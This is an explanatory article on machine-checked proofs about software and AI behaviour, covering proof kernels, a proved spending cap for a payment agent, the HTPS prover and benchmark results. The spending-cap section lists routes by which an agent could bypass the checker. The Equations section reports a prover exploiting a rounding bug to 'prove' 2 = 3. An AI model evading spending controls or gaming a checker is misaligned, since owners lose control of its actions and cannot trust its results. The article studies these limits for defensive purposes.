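# Automated theorem proving for AI behaviour: progress, limits and whether proofs can scale to general-purpose systems

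## What is a machine-checked proof, and what would it say about an AI's actions?

Automated theorem proving is the branch of computer science that deals with programs that find or check mathematical proofs. It developed alongside formal verification, the practice of proving that a system, described mathematically, meets a precise statement of what it must or must not do. Tony Hoare, Edsger Dijkstra and others worked out logical methods for reasoning about programs in the 1960s, but for decades, as Tan (2026) recounts in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, even small proofs took much human effort. Neural networks can now write long proofs with little help, so researchers have begun to ask whether proofs could also cover the behaviour of AI systems. The value of such a proof would depend on exactly what was proved, under which assumptions, and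 who or what checked it.

### Proof assistants, tactics and kernels

A proof assistant is a program, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, that checks statements and proofs written in a formal language. Suppose a user wants to prove that if p and q both hold, then q and p both hold. The user issues commands called tactics, each of which either replaces a goal with simpler subgoals or closes it. One tactic splits the goal "q and p" into two subgoals, q and p, and a second tactic closes each using the assumption that p and q both hold. When no subgoals remain, the proof is finished.

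As tactics run, they build a proof term, a complete formal record of the argument. A small part of the proof assistant, the kernel, then checks whether that record is valid. Tactics can be complex and buggy without much harm. According to *Tactic Proofs*, a chapter of Lean's manual, the worst a faulty tactic can cause is a confusing error message, because the kernel still has to accept the result. *What is the kernel?*, a guide for people who want to write their own Lean checker, calls this design principle the de Bruijn criterion. It lets people rely on the checker alone, regardless of how the proof was found.

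This is why proof assistants suit AI so well. A professor, a brute-force search or a language model of doubtful honesty may have proposed the proof, and the check is the same in each case. (Kernels can have defects of their own, which is one reason why programmers have written several independent ones for Lean.)

### Why finding is hard and checking is cheap

Interactive proof assistants accept nearly any mathematics, but traditionally, as *Mathematical reasoning and the computer* (2025) points out, the user has to type in the key ideas. Automatic provers work without that help, but in more restricted logics. E and Vampire are provers for first-order logic, the logic of "all", "some", "and", "or", "not" and "equals". SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers handle formulas that mix true-or-false logic with arithmetic, arrays and other kinds of data. The best known is Z3, created by Leonardo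 de Moura, who later started Lean partly because of Z3's limits. Lean (2026), a talk by the project's developers, says that Z3 caught thousands of defects at Microsoft, but that its proofs about whole programs were brittle and a minor edit to the code could break them.

Vampire works by refutation. It negates the statement, breaks the result into simple clauses, and combines clauses until it reaches a contradiction. In a recent world championship for such provers, it solved more problems than any other system in every division, its developers report in *The Vampire Diary* (2025). *When Agda met Vampire* (2026) describes three ways a run can end: Vampire reports a theorem, reports a non-theorem, or runs out of time or memory. No improvement to Vampire can rule out the third outcome, because no program can decide for every first-order statement whether it is valid. Each new clause can combine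 with the old ones, so the number of clauses grows fast, and nobody can predict how long the search will take. The search also grows fast in proof assistants, where ten plausible tactics at each of thirty steps give 10³⁰ sequences to try.

The kernel only checks the proof it is given, without searching through alternatives. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, holds more than 270,000 theorems by over 750 contributors. In the November 2026 round of the Lean Kernel Arena, a public benchmark for proof checkers, the official kernel rechecked the whole library in about 34 minutes of computing time, and the fastest independent checker took 63 seconds. The library took people years to write, so these times give a fair idea of how much faster it is to check proofs than to find them. Checking is not always instant, because a short proof may require the kernel to carry out a long calculation.

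The same gap between checking and finding appears in pure mathematics. The Jacobian conjecture was, roughly, that a polynomial map which is reversible near every point is reversible as a whole. In July 2026 mathematicians used the AI model Claude Fable to find a counterexample in three dimensions. Checking it involves calculating a determinant, which is −2 everywhere, and then applying the map to the points (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2). Both land on (−1/4, 0, 0), so the map cannot be reversed. Finding it requires polynomials in which more than a thousand unwanted coefficients all cancel. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, called the verification extremely quick and thought brute force highly unlikely to turn up such a map. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the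 Jacobian Conjecture*, checked the counterexample in Isabelle within a day of the announcement. Their proof covers every finite dimension from three up, and they make no claim about dimension two.

The two families of provers are increasingly used together. In *Lean on Vampire Proofs* (2026), Vampire searches for a proof and then writes out each inference as a small Lean theorem, so users don't have to trust Vampire's roughly 200 inference rules.

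### Proof against testing

A test runs a program on some inputs, while a proof covers all the inputs that its assumptions allow. The developers of Lean report that a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library, from C into Lean. The Lean version passed the existing test suite, and the AI then proved that, for every string of bytes and every compression level, compressing the data and decompressing the result gives back exactly the original, as long as the data is no larger than the output limit.

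No test suite could establish that, because even a 1,024-byte file has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible contents. Passing random tests does put an upper bound on the failure rate, but the bound falls slowly as tests are added. At 95% confidence, 3,000 tests without a failure rule out only rates above about one in a thousand. The bound also assumes that inputs are chosen at random, whereas an attacker searches for one that causes a failure.

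Tests have the advantage of running the real program on a real machine. A proof shows that a mathematical description of the program meets a specification, the precise statement of what the program must or must not do. The zlib round-trip theorem, for example, would also hold for a "compressor" and "decompressor" that both leave their input unchanged, so a guarantee of smaller files would have to be specified separately. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), an account of a large collaboration in Lean, states that a correct and verified proof of a flawed formal statement is mathematically meaningless. Writing the statement can also be a lot of work. Tan notes that for one frontier result in mathematics, a team of experts took a month to translate the key intermediate theorem into Lean, before proving anything.

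### The general form of a safety theorem

Nearly every safety theorem about a system S has the same shape:

for every input x and every world w, if w satisfies the assumptions A, then the behaviour of S on x in w meets the specification φ.

The worlds w come from a world model, the mathematical description of the surroundings in which the system acts. For zlib there is hardly any: bytes go in and bytes come out. For a self-driving car the model has to include the road, the brakes and the other drivers, and here the choice of A becomes delicate. If A permits the other drivers to do anything whatever, then some of them will ram the car and no controller can satisfy "no collisions". If A has them all keep to their lanes, the theorem may be easy to prove, but on the first day when somebody swerves it guarantees nothing. (Some researchers want to build AI safety as a whole on three parts: a world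 model, a specification and a verifier.)

A proof's trusted base is everything that must be correct for the proof to mean what it seems to mean. Even proofs in pure mathematics have one. The Lean manual lists what a user must still trust after following its strictest procedure for checking a proof from an untrusted source: the logic, the kernel that implements it, the checking tool and its sandbox, and the absence of human error in the statement of the theorem. A proof about an AI system adds the world model to that list, and usually also the compiler, the hardware and the sensors.

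### A spending limit, proved

Suppose an AI agent can make payments, and its owner wants it to spend at most 100 units in total. The owner puts a small program, a checker, between the agent and the bank account. The checker keeps a running total s, which starts at 0. When the agent requests a payment of amount a, the checker tests whether s + a ≤ 100. If so, the checker makes the payment and the new total is s + a. Otherwise it blocks the payment and the total stays at s.

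If an agent requests 40, then 50, then 20, then 10, the checker approves the first two payments (total 90), refuses the third, and approves the fourth (total 100). After that it refuses every positive amount.

The theorem is that the total never exceeds 100, however many requests the agent makes. The proof is by induction. At the start the total is 0, which is at most 100. Suppose the total s is at most 100 after some number of requests, and the agent asks for a. If s + a ≤ 100, the new total is s + a, which is at most 100 because the checker has tested that. If s + a > 100, the total stays at s, which is at most 100 by assumption. Each request therefore preserves the bound, so it holds after any number of requests. Logicians call a condition of this kind, true at the start and preserved by every permitted step, an invariant.

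In Lean, the rule and the inductive step take a few lines:

```lean
def step (s a : Nat) : Nat :=
  if s + a ≤ 100 then s + a else s

theorem step_ok (s a : Nat) (h : s ≤ 100) : step s a ≤ 100 := by
  unfold step
  split <;> assumption
```

The tactic `split` creates one subgoal for each branch of the "if", and `assumption` proves each subgoal from an existing hypothesis. Z3 could prove this step unaided by showing that no whole numbers s and a make it false.

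The proof treats the agent only as the source of a sequence of numbers. It covers every sequence, including those in which the agent studies each refusal before choosing its next request. The guarantee therefore holds whether the agent is a random number generator, a language model or a thief. The most attractive feature of this approach is that nobody has to understand or trust the agent for it to hold.

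But the theorem concerns only one number inside one program. If the agent has a second account with its own checker, both theorems hold and the agent can spend 200. If it finds card details in an email and pays through a web form, the request never reaches the checker, so s stays below 100 even though the money is spent. If it spends 30 units on stolen passwords, the checker approves the payment because 30 ≤ 100. The proof is correct in all three cases, but the specification covers less than the owner wanted.

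Other gaps are less obvious. The Lean version uses natural numbers, which are never negative, but the argument on paper also works for negative amounts. An agent that could log a "refund" of 50 that never arrives could then pay out 150 while s stays at or below 100. The proof also assumes the checker handles requests one at a time. If the total is 60 and two requests for 40 arrive together, a checker that reads 60 for both will approve both, bringing the amount paid out to 140.

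That last failure happens in practice. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogued 63 confirmed incidents across 21 software frameworks in which agents built on language models ran over budget, and 11 entries in the wider catalogue involve this kind of race between agents sharing a budget. When Khan reproduced the race, the careless version overspent in all 30 runs, while a counter with a proper lock never did. Khan also built a budget mechanism around the same test as above, and describes the proof of the cap check as trivial, "one line of arithmetic". The assumptions behind the proof are harder to satisfy. The cost of a call to a language model is known only afterwards, so the checker needs an estimate that never falls below the true cost, and Khan's default estimator reserves four to six times what the calls actually cost. The company selling the model must report its charges truthfully. The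 model must also respect the limit on the length of its output, and the guarantee excludes reasoning models because providers bill for hidden reasoning that the limit does not cover. Khan leaves open whether the compiled program, as opposed to its source code, respects the cap.

Without an advance estimate of what each call will consume, we can prove only a weaker theorem. *Agent Contracts* (2026) describes an outside monitor that adds up an agent's consumption after each action and halts the agent once it passes the limit, whatever the agent does. Because the monitor counts only after each action, it cannot stop a single large call from exceeding the limit. If the limit is 100, we can prove only that the total stays below 100 plus the most that a single call can consume. If a single call can consume any amount, the theorem puts no limit on the total.

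An assumption can also be false of the software. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, proved that an agent's work loop must stop within a number of attempts that its operator can calculate beforehand. When they audited their own work, they found six cases of a declared limit that no code enforced. One of these was in the hypothesis of one of their propositions. A kernel would not have caught it, because "if the limit holds, then the loop behaves" is a valid theorem even when the limit does not hold in the program.

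### Five things to prove something about

The spending theorem is about single tool calls. A checker tests each payment, file deletion or email against a rule before it happens, and the proof shows that no request that breaks the rule gets past the checker. Other theorems are about code, including code written by an AI, and can show that a program returns the right answer on every input. A theorem about physical control, such as an AI steering a car or a robot arm, would show that the machine stays within a safe region as long as a model of its motion is accurate. A theorem about a network's weights would bound what the trained network can output over a whole range of inputs. The spending proof didn't need such a bound because it holds for any agent. The most ambitious theorem would show that the system's effects on the open world harm nobody, which would require a mathematical definition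 of harm and a model of everyone the system might affect.

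## How does a neural network search for a proof?

No computer can try all 10³⁰ sequences of thirty tactics, so a prover has to guess which ones are worth trying. In a neural prover, a trained network makes the guesses and a proof assistant checks them. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux and colleagues, May 2022) describes an influential early design, developed mostly at Meta AI. Its search method, HyperTree Proof Search (HTPS), borrows from programs that play chess and Go.

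### GPT-f, the predecessor

Early deep learning systems for theorem proving mostly ranked existing options, such as which known theorem might help with a goal. In *Reinforcement Learning of Theorem Proving* (2018), Kaliszyk, Urban and colleagues had a prover run many simulated proof attempts and learn from them which steps to prefer. The trained prover solved over 40% more problems than a baseline prover within the same number of inferences.

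Some proofs need an expression that isn't on any list, so ranking existing options is not enough. For example, a prover could show that 3 + 2 = 5 by showing that both sides equal 4 + 1, but it would have to come up with 4 + 1 itself. Polu and Sutskever (2020), in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, gave this example to explain why they used a language model, which can write new expressions the same way it writes other text. Their prover, OpenAI's GPT-f, worked in Metamath, a proof system whose only rule is to substitute terms for variables in known theorems.

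GPT-f kept a queue of open goals. It took the goal at the front, sampled 32 tactics for it, applied the valid ones and added the resulting subgoals to the queue. At first, it ordered the queue by the probability the language model gave to the chain of tactics leading to each goal. Each extra tactic lowers that probability, so deep goals moved to the back and the search favoured breadth over depth. Polu and Sutskever then trained the model to predict whether a goal would be solved, and ordered the queue by that prediction. With 32 attempts per theorem, GPT-f proved 56.22% of a held-out test set, compared with 21.16% for the best earlier system.

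In *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) trained a Lean version of GPT-f by expert iteration. In each round, the model tries to prove a large set of statements, and the researchers retrain it with the successful proofs added to its training data. This method needs statements but no human proofs, so the team wrote out 327 competition-style problem statements in Lean as a curriculum. In a separate trial on artificial inequalities, expert iteration eventually solved six problems at the hardest level, while repeated attempts without retraining solved none. But the team thought GPT-f could not chain more than two or three non-trivial steps of reasoning.

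### Why a proof is unlike a game of chess

For example, the tactic for induction on k splits the goal "if n ≤ m, then n + k ≤ m + k" into two subgoals. The first is the case k = 0, which is the assumption n ≤ m. The second is the step from k to k + 1, which a standard library theorem (a + 1 ≤ b + 1 exactly when a ≤ b) reduces to the induction hypothesis.

HTPS represents a search like this as a graph. Each goal is a node, and each tactic is an edge that leads from a goal to a set of subgoals. An edge that leads to several nodes is a hyperedge, hence the name of the method. If the set is empty, the tactic has closed the goal. Jain, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe the same structure as an AND/OR graph in *LEVER*, a more recent search algorithm. A goal is proved if any one of its tactics works, and a tactic works only if all of its subgoals are proved. A finished proof has one tactic for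 each of its goals, and every branch ends in an empty set.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, also uses a neural network to search a branching structure, but Lample and colleagues list several reasons why its method doesn't carry over directly to theorem proving. A chess position has a limited number of legal moves, while the number of possible tactics for a goal is unlimited. The prover can only try a sample of them, and if they all fail, the failures give little indication of where to look next. AlphaZero can also concentrate on its opponent's most likely replies, whereas a prover has to prove every subgoal for the proof to be valid. Finally, a weak move in chess doesn't necessarily lose the game, so exploring it can still provide information. A bad tactic often leaves a subgoal that is impossible to prove, which Meta AI's *Teaching AI advanced mathematical reasoning* (2022)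 calls "just a dead end".

### One pass of the search

HTPS uses a policy model to write tactics for a goal and a critic model to estimate the chance that the prover can solve that goal. The search repeats three steps until it finds a proof or reaches its limit, which was 5,000 expansions per attempt in the Lean evaluations.

**Selection.** Starting at the root, the program picks a tactic for the goal, then a tactic for each resulting subgoal, and so on until it reaches goals it has not yet expanded. HTPS follows every subgoal at once and so selects a partial proof tree, whereas ordinary Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind AlphaZero, follows a single path down. Solving all the open goals at the bottom of the partial tree would complete the proof. The computation stays manageable because most tactics produce only one or two subgoals.

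To choose a tactic t at a goal g, the program compares scores. Leaving aside an adjustment for running several selections before the models respond, the score used for Lean and Metamath is

Q(g,t) + c · P(t|g) · √N(g) / (1 + N(g,t)).

Q(g,t) is the average value so far of tactic t at goal g, P(t|g) is the probability the policy gives t, N(g,t) is how often the search has selected t at g, and N(g) is the sum of N(g,t) over all tactics at g. The constant c sets how much the search explores.

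Suppose c = 1 and a goal has two tactics. The search has selected the first 8 times, with an average value of 0.2 and a policy probability of 0.6, so its score is 0.2 + 0.6 × 3/9 = 0.4. It has selected the second only once, with an average value of 0.1 and a probability of 0.3, so its score is 0.1 + 0.3 × 3/2 = 0.55. The program therefore tries the second tactic again, although its average value and probability are both lower. With c = 0.01, the first tactic would easily score higher. Lample and colleagues found no single setting that suited all theorems, so they drew c at random between 0.01 and 100 for each attempt.

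**Expansion.** The policy model writes between 8 and 48 tactics for each open goal in the selected tree. The proof assistant runs them, and the program adds the valid ones to the graph along with their subgoals. In Lean, the kernel checks the piece of proof that each tactic produces. A goal counts as solved once one of its tactics leaves nothing to prove. If every sampled tactic fails, the program marks the goal as invalid and stops exploring it. A provable statement can get this label if the policy wrote no useful tactics, so a failed search does not show that the theorem is false.

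**Back-propagation.** The program now gives each goal at the bottom of the selected tree a value v. A solved goal gets 1, an invalid goal gets 0, and the critic supplies an estimate for the rest. Values then pass upwards. Since a tactic works only if all its subgoals do, the value of a goal is the product of the values of its children under the selected tactic:

v(g) = v(g₁) × v(g₂) × … × v(gₖ).

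Suppose the selected tactic at the root leads to two children. The first child has two subgoals, one already solved (value 1) and one that looks hard (0.1), so its value is 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. The second child has a single subgoal with value 0.5, so its value is 0.5. The root's value is therefore 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.

For each tactic in the tree, the program adds 1 to the visit count N and adds the new value to a running total W. It then uses the average, Q = W/N, in the next selection. If an earlier pass had given the root's tactic a value of 0.5, then W is now 0.55, N is 2 and Q has dropped from 0.5 to 0.275, so the next pass is more likely to try a different tactic.

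### What the independence assumption costs

Multiplying the values treats the subgoals as independent, which Lample and colleagues assume "for simplicity", but often they aren't. Suppose two subgoals depend on the same trick, and the policy has an even chance of finding it. If it finds the trick it can solve both, so the true chance of success is 0.5, but the product is 0.25. With ten such subgoals the true chance is still 0.5 and the product is about 0.001. The search will therefore tend to neglect tactics that split a goal into many similar cases, even when the same trick would solve them all.

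The product can also be too high. Someone trying to prove that some number x is both greater than 5 and less than 3 could leave x as a hole to fill in later, which Lean calls a metavariable. Each subgoal is easy by itself, since 6 satisfies the first and 2 the second, but no number satisfies both. HTPS groups subgoals that share a metavariable into a single goal, which removes the most obvious cases of this error.

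Later provers kept the branching search but handled its subgoals differently. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, described in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), scores a split goal by the subgoal with the longest expected proof, so ten similar cases count no more than one. The company Harmonic's prover, described in *Aristotle* (2025), works on the hardest subgoal first. Treating overlapping subgoals exactly may be impractical. Jain and colleagues, whose algorithm looks for the lowest-cost proof, point out that if the cost of a shared subgoal counts only once, finding that proof is NP-hard in general, which means no known fast method always works.

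These errors affect only where the prover searches. A badly wrong critic can waste all the compute allotted to the search, but it can't make Lean's kernel accept an invalid proof.

### Training while searching

The Lean and Metamath models had about 600 million parameters. The team first trained them on the text of mathematics papers, then on goal-and-tactic pairs from human proofs. The Metamath model used about a million pairs from Metamath's library, and the Lean model used 144,000 from Lean's. Without this initial training, the models would never have written a valid tactic.

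The next development was online training, in which a controller hands out statements to many copies of the prover, which search at the same time. Each finished search goes straight into the training data, and the provers load the latest version of the models every five minutes. Expert iteration, by contrast, completes a whole round of searches before retraining. To compare the two, the team ran a test on a set of mathematical identities, updating the provers every five minutes, every hour or every six hours. More frequent updates gave faster progress and a better final result.

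The policy learns only from successful searches, and only from part of each. By the end of a search the graph may contain several proofs of the theorem, along with proofs of side goals that turned out not to matter. The team kept the smallest proof of the main theorem, measured by number of steps in Metamath and by running time in Lean. Some experiments on a smaller set-up, with 48 GPUs, show how much this matters:

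| Training data for the policy | Metamath validation | Metamath test | Identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| All frequently visited goals, as in AlphaZero | 51.6% | 54.4% | 37.5% |
| All proofs of the main theorem | 57.4% | 54.8% | 37.5% |
| Smallest proof of the main theorem | 68.6% | 57.4% | 71.3% |
| All proofs of every solved goal | 61.2% | 57.2% | 40.6% |
| Smallest proof of every solved goal | 65.0% | 58.8% | 78.1% |

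(The Metamath figures are for eight attempts per theorem. The provers trained on the validation statements and the identities, but not on the test statements.)

Training on the smallest proofs worked best in every comparison, probably because the first proof a search finds contains many unnecessary steps. The prover's first proof that sin(2π + x) = sin(x) had 353 steps, while its best had 69. A policy trained on the longer proof learns to imitate the unnecessary steps too. The benefit of keeping proofs of side goals in the training data is less clear, since they improved results on the identities and slightly on the Metamath test set but worsened them on the validation set.

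In Lean, choosing training proofs by running time also changed the style of the proofs the model wrote. Some of Lean's powerful automatic tactics are slow and hide the argument. A model trained on the fastest proofs used the automatic simplifier less, and explicit rewriting much more, than a model trained on the shallowest proofs. After three days, the first model had solved 50.4% of a set of competition problems and the second had solved 47.5%.

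The critic can also learn from failed searches. Its training target is 1 for a solved goal and 0 for an invalid one. For a goal that the search visited often but neither solved nor found invalid, the target is the average value Q of its best tactic. Polu and Sutskever had set the target to 0 for every unsolved goal, and when Lample and colleagues tried this on the identities, the success rate fell from 78.1% to 63.1%. Removing the critic and giving every open goal a value of 0.5 did better, at 65.6%. Many unsolved goals are provable, so a critic trained to score them 0 steers the search away from good routes. On the Metamath test set, though, both targets gave 57.4%, and having no critic gave 52.2%.

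Lample and colleagues trained and evaluated each configuration only once because of the cost. A difference of one or two points on a thousand theorems could be due to chance, but the gaps of 15 points or more on the identities are less likely to be.

### Results in Lean

The main Lean benchmark was miniF2F, which has 244 competition problems in a validation set and 244 in a test set. In the table, "seen" means that the prover practised on those statements during training, without access to their proofs.

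| Prover and practice statements | miniF2F validation | miniF2F test | Curriculum (327 problems) | Training compute (A100 GPU days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTPS, human proofs only | 38.5% | 35.3% | 20.8% | 50 |
| GPT-f, curriculum | 47.3% | 36.6% | 30.6% (seen) | 2,000 |
| HTPS, curriculum, one day | 46.7% | 38.9% | 33.6% (seen) | 230 |
| HTPS, curriculum, seven days | 47.5% | 40.6% | 42.5% (seen) | 1,620 |
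| HTPS, miniF2F validation | 58.6% (seen) | 41.0% | 32.1% | 1,360 |

The unseen figures are for 64 attempts per problem. The seen figures count every problem that the prover solved at least once during training.

On the test set, which neither prover had practised on, the best version of HTPS reached 41.0% and GPT-f 36.6%. That is a difference of about 11 problems. Some of it came from extra training data, artificial theorems that the team had generated and translated into Lean. Without them HTPS scored 38.5%. Equal numbers of attempts also don't mean equal amounts of search, because GPT-f made 512 expansions per attempt and HTPS up to 5,000. The saving in training compute is more impressive. After one day HTPS was already ahead of GPT-f on the test set, with about a ninth of the GPU time. (The count leaves out ordinary processors, and each of the 200 provers ran Lean on 48 processor cores.)

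HTPS solved 139 of the 327 curriculum problems in seven days, while GPT-f solved 100. Both provers had attempted these problems during training, but HTPS had made far more attempts. It tried each problem about 250 times on the first day alone, while GPT-f made eight attempts per round.

The last two rows of the table show how much practice on a statement helps. The version that practised on the curriculum solved 42.5% of it, while the version that practised on the validation set solved 32.1%. On the validation set, the version that had practised on it solved 58.6% and the other solved 47.5%. Practice therefore added about ten percentage points, although part of that comes from the more generous way of counting. On the test set, which was new to both versions, their scores were almost the same.

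In November 2022, Meta AI announced a higher figure of 67% on the validation set and reported that the prover had solved ten problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The announcement described the ten problems as unseen but did not specify which statements the prover had trained on to reach 67%, so that figure can't be treated as a success rate on new problems.

### Results in Metamath

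The Metamath experiments used 1,000 theorems for validation and 1,000 for testing. During online training, the provers practised on the validation statements and proved 82.6% of them at least once. Repeated attempts alone don't explain this result, because in a smaller experiment a fixed model levelled off at 66% however many attempts it made, while one that kept learning passed 74% after seven days.

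On the unseen test theorems, online training raised the success rate from 55.8% to 65.6% with eight attempts per theorem, and from 61.2% to 72.4% with 32. Training on some theorems therefore helped with others, but the gains were smaller than on the validation set, where the rate with eight attempts rose from 61.0% to 81.0%. The model's lead on the validation theorems over the test theorems, with eight attempts, grew from about 5 points to about 15.

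Lample and colleagues compare their results with the 56.2% that GPT-f scored on its own test set, but the two test sets differ. Rute (2022) pointed out in *Paper*, a discussion thread on the Lean community's chat server, that GPT-f's test theorems were a random sample, while HTPS's were all theorems that no other proof in the library uses. These may be easier, because people working in Metamath tend to put the hard work into lemmas, which leaves the final theorem with a short proof. A member of the HTPS team replied that early experiments had shown no difference between the two ways of splitting the library, but that the team had not repeated the check at the end.

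Rute also defended practising on the target statements. The prover is never given their proofs, so no answers leak, and a mathematician who has broken a project into lemmas could leave a prover running on them for days. An engineer who wants to verify one particular program is in the same position, so the relevant figure is the success rate after a week of practice. The test-set rate is a better guide to how a prover will do on a statement it has not practised on.

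### Proofs of false and misstated theorems

The identities came from an environment called Equations, which the team wrote for quick experiments. It has simple rules such as A + B = B + A, and no human proofs to learn from. The prover trained on randomly generated theorems, then practised on 160 identities from trigonometry and related areas, and solved 91.3% of them. A model without online training never solved more than 36%, even after a similar number of attempts.

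The prover reached 100% by exploiting a flaw in an early version of Equations. To save time, the environment checked equations without variables numerically and accepted them if the two sides came out equal. One of its rules allows a prover to replace A = B with eᴬ = eᴮ. Starting from 2 = 3, the prover applied the exponential twice, changed the sign of both sides and applied the exponential again. Both sides were then so close to zero that the computer rounded them to zero, and the environment accepted 0 = 0 as the end of a proof that 2 = 3. The team then restricted numerical checks to fractions, which a computer can handle exactly.

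The prover wasn't trained to cheat, but it learned from whatever the checker accepted, and over thousands of searches it could find proofs that relied on a bug in the checker. Lean's kernel guards against this kind of error but not against an incorrectly stated theorem. One of the olympiad problems that HTPS solved in Lean used natural numbers, for which Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0, and this gave one of the hypotheses a meaning the translator hadn't intended. The proof was valid for the statement as written but failed once the statement was corrected.

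### Where the practice problems come from

HTPS could find very long proofs when each step was simple, such as a 117-step proof of an identity involving tangents, but it struggled with olympiad problems that need an original idea. In the thread that Rute started, Timothée Lacroix of the HTPS team wrote that the gap to truly "insightful" olympiad proofs remained quite large. He added that the team had believed in OpenAI's hand-written curriculum, but that a supply of statements did not seem to be enough.

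Programs for chess and Go can train by playing against themselves, so their opponent improves as they do. A prover has no opponent, so if a statement is too hard, the search fails and the method doesn't produce an easier one to practise on first. Polu and colleagues solved 100 of their 327 problems and took this as a sign that the curriculum had too few problems of intermediate difficulty. Lample and colleagues concluded that existing libraries would probably not supply enough training data in the long run, and that provers would need new theorems generated automatically. AlphaProof later trained on about 80 million formal statements, which a language model had translated from about a million problems in ordinary language.

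## How good have machine provers become since 2022?

In 2022, the prover HTPS solved 100 of the 244 test problems in miniF2F, and by July 2025 another prover had solved 243. Over those three years, language models went from suggesting single tactics to writing whole proofs. In 2026, teams of general-purpose coding agents formalized some of the longest proofs in mathematics, and AI systems settled several famous open problems with proofs that Lean accepted.

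### AlphaProof and translated problems

AlphaProof searched tactic by tactic, as HTPS did. Its network learned to propose tactics and to estimate how much of the proof remained, and after each tactic Lean returned either an error or the new goals. The main change from HTPS was the supply of practice problems. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each of its 80 million translated statements, so even a bad translation could be useful. If the translator dropped the condition n > 0 and the statement failed at n = 0, AlphaProof could disprove it and Lean could check the disproof.

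For the hardest problems, Hubert and colleagues generated millions of variants of each one and trained AlphaProof on them before it solved the original.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, and a separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, which Google DeepMind (2024) described as the first AI result at the level of a silver medallist. Experts had translated the problems into formal language beforehand, and some solutions took up to three days, while human contestants get nine hours in total.

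### Whole proofs and error messages

A prover that works tactic by tactic has to run Lean after every step. A large language model can instead write a complete proof, which Lean either accepts or rejects with a list of errors. The model searches by attempting many separate proofs of the same statement, since one accepted proof is enough. Researchers train such models on proofs that Lean has accepted, or by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for an accepted proof and 0 for a rejected one.

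A reward of 0 doesn't show where a long proof went wrong. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, therefore also used Lean's check of each tactic. If the first error in a five-tactic proof is in the third tactic, the first two tactics get a partial score. The other three get the score for an error, because the model wrote the last two after the proof had already gone wrong. With 64 attempts per problem, this training modestly raised one model's miniF2F score, from 56.7% to 59.2%. Its score on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems, stayed at about 19%.

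Models can also use Lean's error messages to repair a proof. A message identifies the line that failed and often the goal that remained, so the model can rewrite that part and try again. Another method is to outline the proof first by stating a few intermediate claims and marking each with `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Lean checks that the claims together imply the theorem, and the prover then works on each claim separately.

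Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of the field, collected published scores on the miniF2F test set. These are some of them:

| Date | Prover | Score | Method and effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | HTPS | 41.0% | Tree search, 64 attempts |
| August 2024 | DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | 63.5% | Whole proofs combined with tree search, 32 runs of 6,400 generations |
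| April 2025 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 88.9% | Training on proofs built from subgoals, 8,192 attempts |
| July 2025 | Delta-Prover | 95.9% | The general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Pro with outlines and repair, 16,384 attempts |
| July 2025 | Seed-Prover | 99.6% | Repeated rounds of repair, no fixed total |
| September 2025 | HILBERT | 99.2% | A general-purpose model divides the problem and a specialised prover fills the gaps |

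The provers ran different versions of Lean and its library, sometimes on different translations of the problems, and the effort per problem varied enormously. More attempts explain part of the rise, but not all of it. Kim and Yun's model reached 59.2% by writing 64 proofs per problem, while each of HTPS's 64 attempts was a whole tree search. (The newer model is also about twelve times larger.)

Only one miniF2F problem remains unsolved, so the test can no longer measure progress, and researchers have moved to harder ones. First Proof uses research problems whose solutions mathematicians have kept unpublished. In its October 2026 round, thirty experts refereed proofs written in ordinary language by five AI systems. A proof could pass with small errors that were easy to correct. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, called once per problem, produced passing proofs for seven of the ten problems at a total cost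 of $36. ProofCouncil, a more elaborate system, produced them for nine at a total cost of $1,888.

### Coding agents

By 2026 a prover no longer needed special training. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) describes a general coding agent connected to Lean and to tools for searching Lean's library. The agent's underlying model had general training in code and mathematics, but no further training for proving. The agent decides whether to look up a theorem, split a problem, test an idea or repair a file, and Lean returns compiler errors and unsolved goals.

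This agent proved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition, a hard mathematics contest for undergraduates. Seed-Prover 1.5, a specialised prover, proved 11. The agent took 30 minutes on each of the two quickest problems and 34 hours on the one that Seed-Prover 1.5 missed. Its proof of that problem was 3,263 lines long. *Numina Fuse* (2026) describes a system that followed a prescribed sequence of steps at the start of the year. Its developers then moved towards an orchestrator that chooses the next step itself.

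Agents also made much larger projects possible. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prove2Me*, mention a team of agents that formalized a 500-page graduate textbook on combinatorics in about a week. A textbook divides fairly naturally into chapters and exercises, but a single deep theorem is harder to split up because each part depends on many others.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, after a reviewer had found a serious gap in an earlier version. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began a project, funded for five years, to formalize a proof in Lean. In September 2026 Anthropic released a complete Lean proof. Agents running its model Claude had written it in eleven days that August.

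The agents followed the approach of Wiles and his former student Richard Taylor. A counterexample to the theorem would produce a particular elliptic curve, which is defined by a cubic equation. Wiles's argument shows that this curve must correspond to a modular form, a highly symmetric kind of function. A theorem of Kenneth Ribet would then require a modular form of a type that doesn't exist, so there can be no counterexample.

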